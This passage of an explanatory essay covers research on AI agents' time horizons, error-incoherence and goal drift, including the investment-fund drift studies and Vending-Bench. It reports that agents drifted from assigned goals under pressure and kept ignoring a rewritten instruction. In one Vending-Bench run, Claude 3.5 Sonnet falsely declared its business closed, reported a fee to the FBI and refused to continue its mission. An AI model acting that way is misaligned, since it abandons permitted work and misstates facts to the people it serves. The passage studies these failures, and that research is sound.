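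In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of about 55 minutes, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). METR has too few long tasks to give more than a lower bound for the newer model. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are classed as 16 hours or longer. A few successes or failures on these five could change the estimate a lot, and METR calls all values above 16 hours unreliable. It also lists recent models that have no published horizon, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

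An agent with a 16-hour horizon may work for far less than 16 hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's horizon can't be converted into the one Sinha and colleagues measured, partly because METR allows mistakes along the way. An agent that follows a false lead and then recovers can still succeed, whereas Sinha and colleagues counted a run as failed after its first error.

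METR also defines a long task strictly. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical example is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The million moves of the Hanoi puzzle also have to follow one another, but each needs only the present position and the last move, while debugging depends much more on remembering earlier steps.

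In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI systems hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. It is therefore much easier for the time horizon to grow from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Repeated attempts at the same task indicate how much success depends on chance. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Random draws changed the steps it took on these tasks, but not the result. The result varied between attempts only on the remaining third.

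### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves. An agent may face the same risk of failure in each minute of work, as measured in human time. If T is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The 80% horizon should then be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70 of it and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR first estimated 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Its March 2026 figures are about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. The predicted ratio of 0.32 lies between the two.

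Ord suggested that a long task consists of many smaller ones, that failing any of them fails the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. He judged that his curve fitted about as well as METR's more complicated one, but he hadn't tested this formally. People did better on long tasks than a constant risk of failure would predict. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was still above 20%.

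Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter for changes in the risk over time:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

A κ of 1 means the risk of failure is constant, and a κ below 1 means it falls as the task goes on. κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. This led Ord to drop the assumption of constant risk in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). However, the data didn't clearly favor the Weibull curve over METR's, and the two give very different estimates at high reliability. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve than on METR's.

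The risk can also appear to fall even when it is constant within each task, because most of the successes at great length come from the easier tasks, as in the earlier mixture of easy and hard stories. Ord pointed out this possibility in a footnote, and Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's and Hamilton's can't rule out a risk that rises within each task.

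Zhao uses repeated attempts to test whether the risk of failure stays constant within a task. If it does, an agent should succeed twice in a row on one-hour tasks about as often as it succeeds once on two-hour tasks of the same kind, because the total risk is the same. If the risk falls over time, the second hour of a long task is safer than the first hour of a new one, so the agent should succeed more often on the two-hour tasks.

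None of Zhao's main analyses found clear evidence of a falling risk. For the five strongest models in METR's older dataset, the comparison pointed to a rising risk. In the newer dataset, it pointed to a rising risk for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of them when Zhao included only tasks whose human times came from timed attempts. These results assume that attempts are independent and that the mix of hard and easy tasks doesn't change with length. Even a clear rise wouldn't prove that agents get worse as they work, because long tasks may be harder per minute.

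Ord's half-life is useful for rough estimates near the 50% horizon, but there is no good evidence yet on whether an agent's risk of failing rises or falls during METR's tasks. To find out, researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths. They have done this with the running total, a much simpler task, where the risk rose for models that didn't reason first.

### What carries the plan

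In these long runs, text that the model can reread supplies most of what it needs to continue, so it doesn't require a latent plan that lasts from beginning to end. In the running-total task, each turn provides the next words. MAKER includes the full strategy in each of its million prompts. METR's agents receive written instructions and can read the results of their own actions.

Shortening the history leaves the model fewer mistakes to imitate, but may also remove the plan. The running total didn't have this problem because the last total sums up everything before it. If the software kept only the latest page of Ruth's story, the model would have no record of the letter. A short note could solve this by recording that the letter is in her handbag, that the nephew doesn't know and that she will speak at dinner. But an error in the note could do more damage than an error in the full text,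 because the model would have nothing to check it against. MAKER's description of the disks is such a note, and the program holds a vote before accepting each new version.

Feedback from tools can reveal mistakes that a model might miss by rereading its own text. An agent may write that a program works and treat this as a fact until a test fails. The test result is new information, whereas a model that just reconsiders its answer has only the same text to go on. *The Ineliminable Anchor* warns that asking a model to reconsider can turn correct answers into wrong ones. Suppose a review corrects half of all wrong answers but makes 5% of the right ones wrong. A model that had 80% of its answers right would improve to 86%, but one that had 95% right would drop to about 93%. A good model may therefore gain little from checking its work without outside evidence, or even do worse.

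Training can also make a model more likely to recover from its mistakes. Rewarding it for the final result of its own attempts lets it practice continuing after an error. Ranzato and colleagues used a similar approach to counter exposure bias. The stability of the Qwen3 thinking models is consistent with this, although it may be partly due to the removal of old reasoning.

All of these supports serve a goal set by someone else. The user states it, the software keeps it in the context, and tests measure progress toward it. A character's own aim would have little of this support. Ruth's intention would be repeated in the prompt only if the story or a note stated it, and no tool would detect her drifting from it. The horizons measure how long models can keep working on assigned tasks, not how long a character's own aims would last, so METR would record a failure if an agent abandoned its task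 to pursue its own aim for 16 hours.

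## Whether longer runs pursue a goal less consistently

Success rates are a poor measure of how steadily a model pursues a goal. An agent may fail METR's test because it steadily pursues an aim of its own, or pass after abandoning the task twice and coming back to it. Researchers have instead measured steadiness by comparing repeated attempts at the same task and by following a single attempt from beginning to end.

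### Failures that repeat and failures that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, compared repeated attempts. A failing model may make the same mistake every time, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or a different mistake each time. They split the error accordingly:

error = bias² + variance

The bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. The variance measures how widely the attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

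error-incoherence = variance / error

Both quantities are sums over all the questions in a set.

Suppose a model tries to repair a program 30 times, and the repaired program passes a test 24 times. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.8 and the correct score is 1. The squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the error is 0.20. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0.16/0.20, or 0.8.

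That this equals the pass rate is no coincidence. For a test with pass rate p, the ratio is p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p. For a set of tests it is

Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p)

which is the chance that a second attempt passes a test that the first attempt failed. At 0.8, a retry would fix four failures out of five. At 0, the model fails the same tests every time. (For multiple-choice questions, the main results use a logarithmic version of the split, but the squared version gives a similar picture.)

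A high ratio doesn't mean that a model fails often. A model that passes a test 99 times in 100 has a ratio of 0.99 on it, while a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a ratio of 0. In a summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues reply that they mainly care about what errors look like, not how often they occur. That is a fair answer, but it means that the ratio doesn't describe a model's behavior in general, since the 99 successful attempts may all have followed the same plan.

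### Longer reasoning and harder questions

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives. Each model answered each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 attempts used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, with three samples for each set, so some of the variance on those two benchmarks comes from the prompt rather than from sampling.

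When the researchers sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length in every model and task. They call this their most robust finding.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared long and short attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at the median length for GPQA and at the median number of actions for SWE-bench. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence, even though both halves were about equally accurate on average.

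Models with the same accuracy can have very different ratios. If a model always passes half the tests and always fails the other half, its pass rate is 50% and its ratio is 0. If it passes each test half the time, its pass rate is still 50%, but its ratio is 0.5.

The comparison removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show that length causes the inconsistency. A long argument can make more answers seem plausible than a short one, and this may be a property of the question, regardless of who answers it. An attempt may also be long because it has already gone wrong. A model that rechecks its first answer writes more, and may be more likely to end up with an unusual answer.

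A better test would have the experimenter set the length, not the model. The study comes closest to this with the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much a model may reason. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This is evidence against the simplest reading of the main result, that more reasoning by itself makes failures less consistent. Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets may help because they improve backtracking and error correction. The budget's effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short attempts.

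They also suggest a general reason to expect the rise, which is that variance accumulates over a run unless something corrects it. But bias accumulates too. Suppose each of n steps adds an independent error with average m and variance σ². Then

bias² = n²m²

variance = nσ²

error-incoherence = σ² / (σ² + nm²)

This ratio falls as n grows. With m = 0.1 and σ = 1, it is 91% after 10 steps, 50% after 100 and 9% after 1,000. A small push in a constant direction eventually outweighs any amount of independent noise. Something else must therefore explain the measured rise, such as early forks that lead different attempts to different answers.

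### Larger models and averaged answers

Model size had no consistent effect. On easy MMLU questions, the larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than the smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, but this trend was noisy. The paper states that larger and more intelligent systems are "often more incoherent", but the authors' summary calls the relationship inconsistent. The summary fits the language-model results better.

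Some of the evidence comes from very small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million weights. Hägele and colleagues trained them to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. The networks used greedy decoding, and the variance came from 4,096 different starting points, so the experiment doesn't test whether random draws disrupt a plan.

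Averaging several answers reduced error-incoherence, as theory predicts. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini for each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, and the bias stayed the same. In the program-repair example, averaging groups of four would lower the variance from 0.16 to 0.04, which equals the squared bias, so error-incoherence would be 0.5. With groups of 16, it would be 0.2.

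MAKER's voting on the Hanoi puzzle works for the same reason. Neither method helps much once an agent has acted in the world, because the agent can't average payments it has already sent the way it can average 16 answers.

### A steady character in every run

Variation between runs is weak evidence about how consistent each run is. Suppose Ruth speaks at the dinner in half of all runs and blackmails the nephew in the other half, but never wavers within a run. If speaking counts as the right result, error-incoherence is 0.5. If she instead changed her mind in every scene but always ended up silent, error-incoherence would be 0.

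The two kinds of variation add up. Let x be 1 for a scene in which Ruth works toward the disclosure and 0 for any other scene. If all runs have the same number of scenes, then

variance of x = variance between the runs' averages + average variance within a run

A variance of 0.25 can come entirely from differences between runs, as when half the runs consist only of ones and half only of zeros, or entirely from variation within runs, as when every run alternates between one and zero.

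Even if a model picks its aim by chance, the text it has already written can keep it to that aim. If the model infers its character from that text, its behavior should differ widely between runs but stay steady within each.

Error-incoherence also combines failures that have different causes:

- An instruction is still in the context but no longer influences what the agent writes.
- The agent never looks for a fact it needs, though a single tool call would supply it.
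- The agent has all the relevant information but gives the wrong consideration priority.

Experiments could separate these mechanisms. If repeating the instruction just before the decision corrects the behavior, the instruction had lost its influence. If prompting the agent to investigate first corrects it, the agent had failed to look. Failures that persist after both changes are more likely to reflect wrong priorities. Hägele and colleagues didn't study the mechanisms, so we can't tell from their ratio which one becomes more common in longer attempts.

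### Drift in a simulated investment fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time, within single runs. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund and was assigned one of two goals, raising profits or keeping carbon emissions low. It had to choose between stocks that served one goal and stocks that served the other. As the quarters passed, the agent received news articles and stakeholder emails that favored the goal it had not been assigned, but it was never ordered to switch.

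The researchers compared the share of its budget that the agent spent on the right stocks with and without such pressure. If the share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift score would be 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds per condition.

When the prompt only stated the goal, drift scores after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. A stronger prompt, which told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and ignore the other, reduced drift in every case. So some of the original drift may have come from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a fund manager would normally pay attention to stakeholders.

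In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to its lasting goal of low emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even when the profit phase lasted 64 quarters and over 90,000 tokens, but in the most difficult conditions it kept a few stocks it should have sold. All the models were worse at selling old holdings than at buying the right new ones.

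Arike and colleagues then tested three possible causes.

1. To see whether distance from the instructions mattered, they replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower than after a real profit phase, except in how much Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to sell.
2. To see whether agents were copying a pattern, they kept the users' messages but replaced the agent's own turns with random strings. The more such turns the context contained, the more the agents drifted.
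3. To see whether the reasoning in the history mattered, they exchanged histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history. When Claude continued GPT-4o mini's, it bought some of the wrong stocks for the first time.

They conclude that pattern-matching is the main cause, but call their evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. The differences in the exchange of histories usually weren't significant either. The first test is still good evidence that instructions don't lose influence merely because many tokens follow them, but it doesn't rule out that more distracting text could weaken them.

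The study can't show how much random draws contributed to the differences between runs, because each seed also changed the messages the agent received.

### Taking over from an agent that drifted

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the fund experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With a strong prompt and ten seeds, none of the newer models drifted over 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

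They also changed the score to reflect the fund's current holdings. For a fully invested fund, the new score equals the share of money in the wrong stocks, so it returns to 0 when the agent sells them. The earlier score added up investments over the whole run, so past mistakes still counted after an agent had corrected them.

The newer models did much worse when they had to continue from another model's mistakes. GPT-4o mini managed the fund for the first 30 quarters and drifted from the assigned goal. Another model then took over for ten quarters, with the same instructions and GPT-4o mini's history in its context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse. Models that reasoned before acting resisted it more, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

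The instructions were still in the context, so their removal can't explain this. The history conflicted with them. But the new model also took over a portfolio full of the wrong stocks and had to work out how to sell them. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. In a version where the goal changed, many models invested new money correctly but left old holdings untouched. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required agents to use the entire budget, but the models may still have had the right goal and carried it out poorly.

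All the takeovers under pressure started from one GPT-4o mini run, so a different history might have been easier or harder to resist. Results also varied greatly between runs of the same model. Small changes in the context seem to have determined whether some models recovered, and random draws may have contributed.

A further experiment made each model continue its own history. The model pursued profit for 15 quarters, then the researchers rewrote the original instructions to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did too.

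This is the clearest case in these studies of earlier text outweighing an instruction. After the edit, the context contained an order to reduce emissions, followed by 15 quarters in which the agent had apparently ignored it. The agent kept ignoring it, much as models self-condition on their own arithmetic errors.

The effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while under pressure from messages and deaths in the queue to treat the sickest first. Every newer model except Qwen3-235B recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini, possibly because sorting a queue is simpler than rearranging a portfolio. The researchers used only five seeds here, and some drift may reflect a preference for saving lives more than a loss of the goal.

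### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents could stay on course without the deliberate pressure that the investment agents faced. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. It had to order goods by email, restock the machine, set prices and collect the money. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and usually used about 25 million tokens. The agent could read only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history at any time, but it could save notes and search them later.

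The table gives results for five of the models, with five runs each. Net worth includes cash and unsold goods, and the last two columns are averages.

| Model | Mean net worth | Net worth in worst run | Days until sales stopped | Days until context was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
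| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |

One person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing.

Most failures began when a supplier's email gave a delivery date and the agent assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived. When restocking failed, it often looked for another explanation instead of waiting until later in the day. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. It refused an automatic instruction to continue its mission, saying the business no longer existed. The agent still had the instruction, but its own earlier messages contained the false claim that the business had closed, which made continuing seem pointless. It could have discovered the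 truth by checking the inventory.

Agents rarely recovered, but some did. By message 245 of one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash had announced that its business had failed. Hundreds of messages later, it began to write a story about itself as a despairing agent. Within the story, it reread an old email, noticed the date and worked out that the goods had arrived after its attempt to restock. It then restocked the machine and made some sales. So an agent can sometimes recover even from a very long derailment if the evidence it needs is still available.

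Random token sampling probably helps determine which runs fail, since the same model with the same instructions could run a profitable business or sell nothing. But the simulation also varied randomly, both in customer demand and in the suppliers' replies, which another model wrote. To isolate the effect of the agent's sampling, researchers could rerun the agent many times from the same morning, when a delivery is late. If sampling determines what happens next, the agent would wait in some runs and overreact in others.

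Backlund and Petersson examined whether failures came from a full context. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day the context filled up and the average day sales stopped was only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. A growing input therefore can't be the whole explanation. Losing old text could still matter, because a full context stops growing and starts dropping its oldest messages. That would fit the timing of Sonnet's failures but not Haiku's.

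GPT-4o mini agents that could read 60,000 tokens of history did worse than those that could read 10,000. If lost instructions were the main problem, the longer history should have helped. The result fits better with old text interfering, although it comes from a few runs with very different outcomes. Notes weren't a reliable remedy, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote itself a long summary every day and never retrieved it.

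These models are old by 2026 standards, and their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current agents. *AutoVend* (2026) reports that Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year, and that in a related Arena several agents compete, each running one vending machine. *AutoVend* also points out that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.
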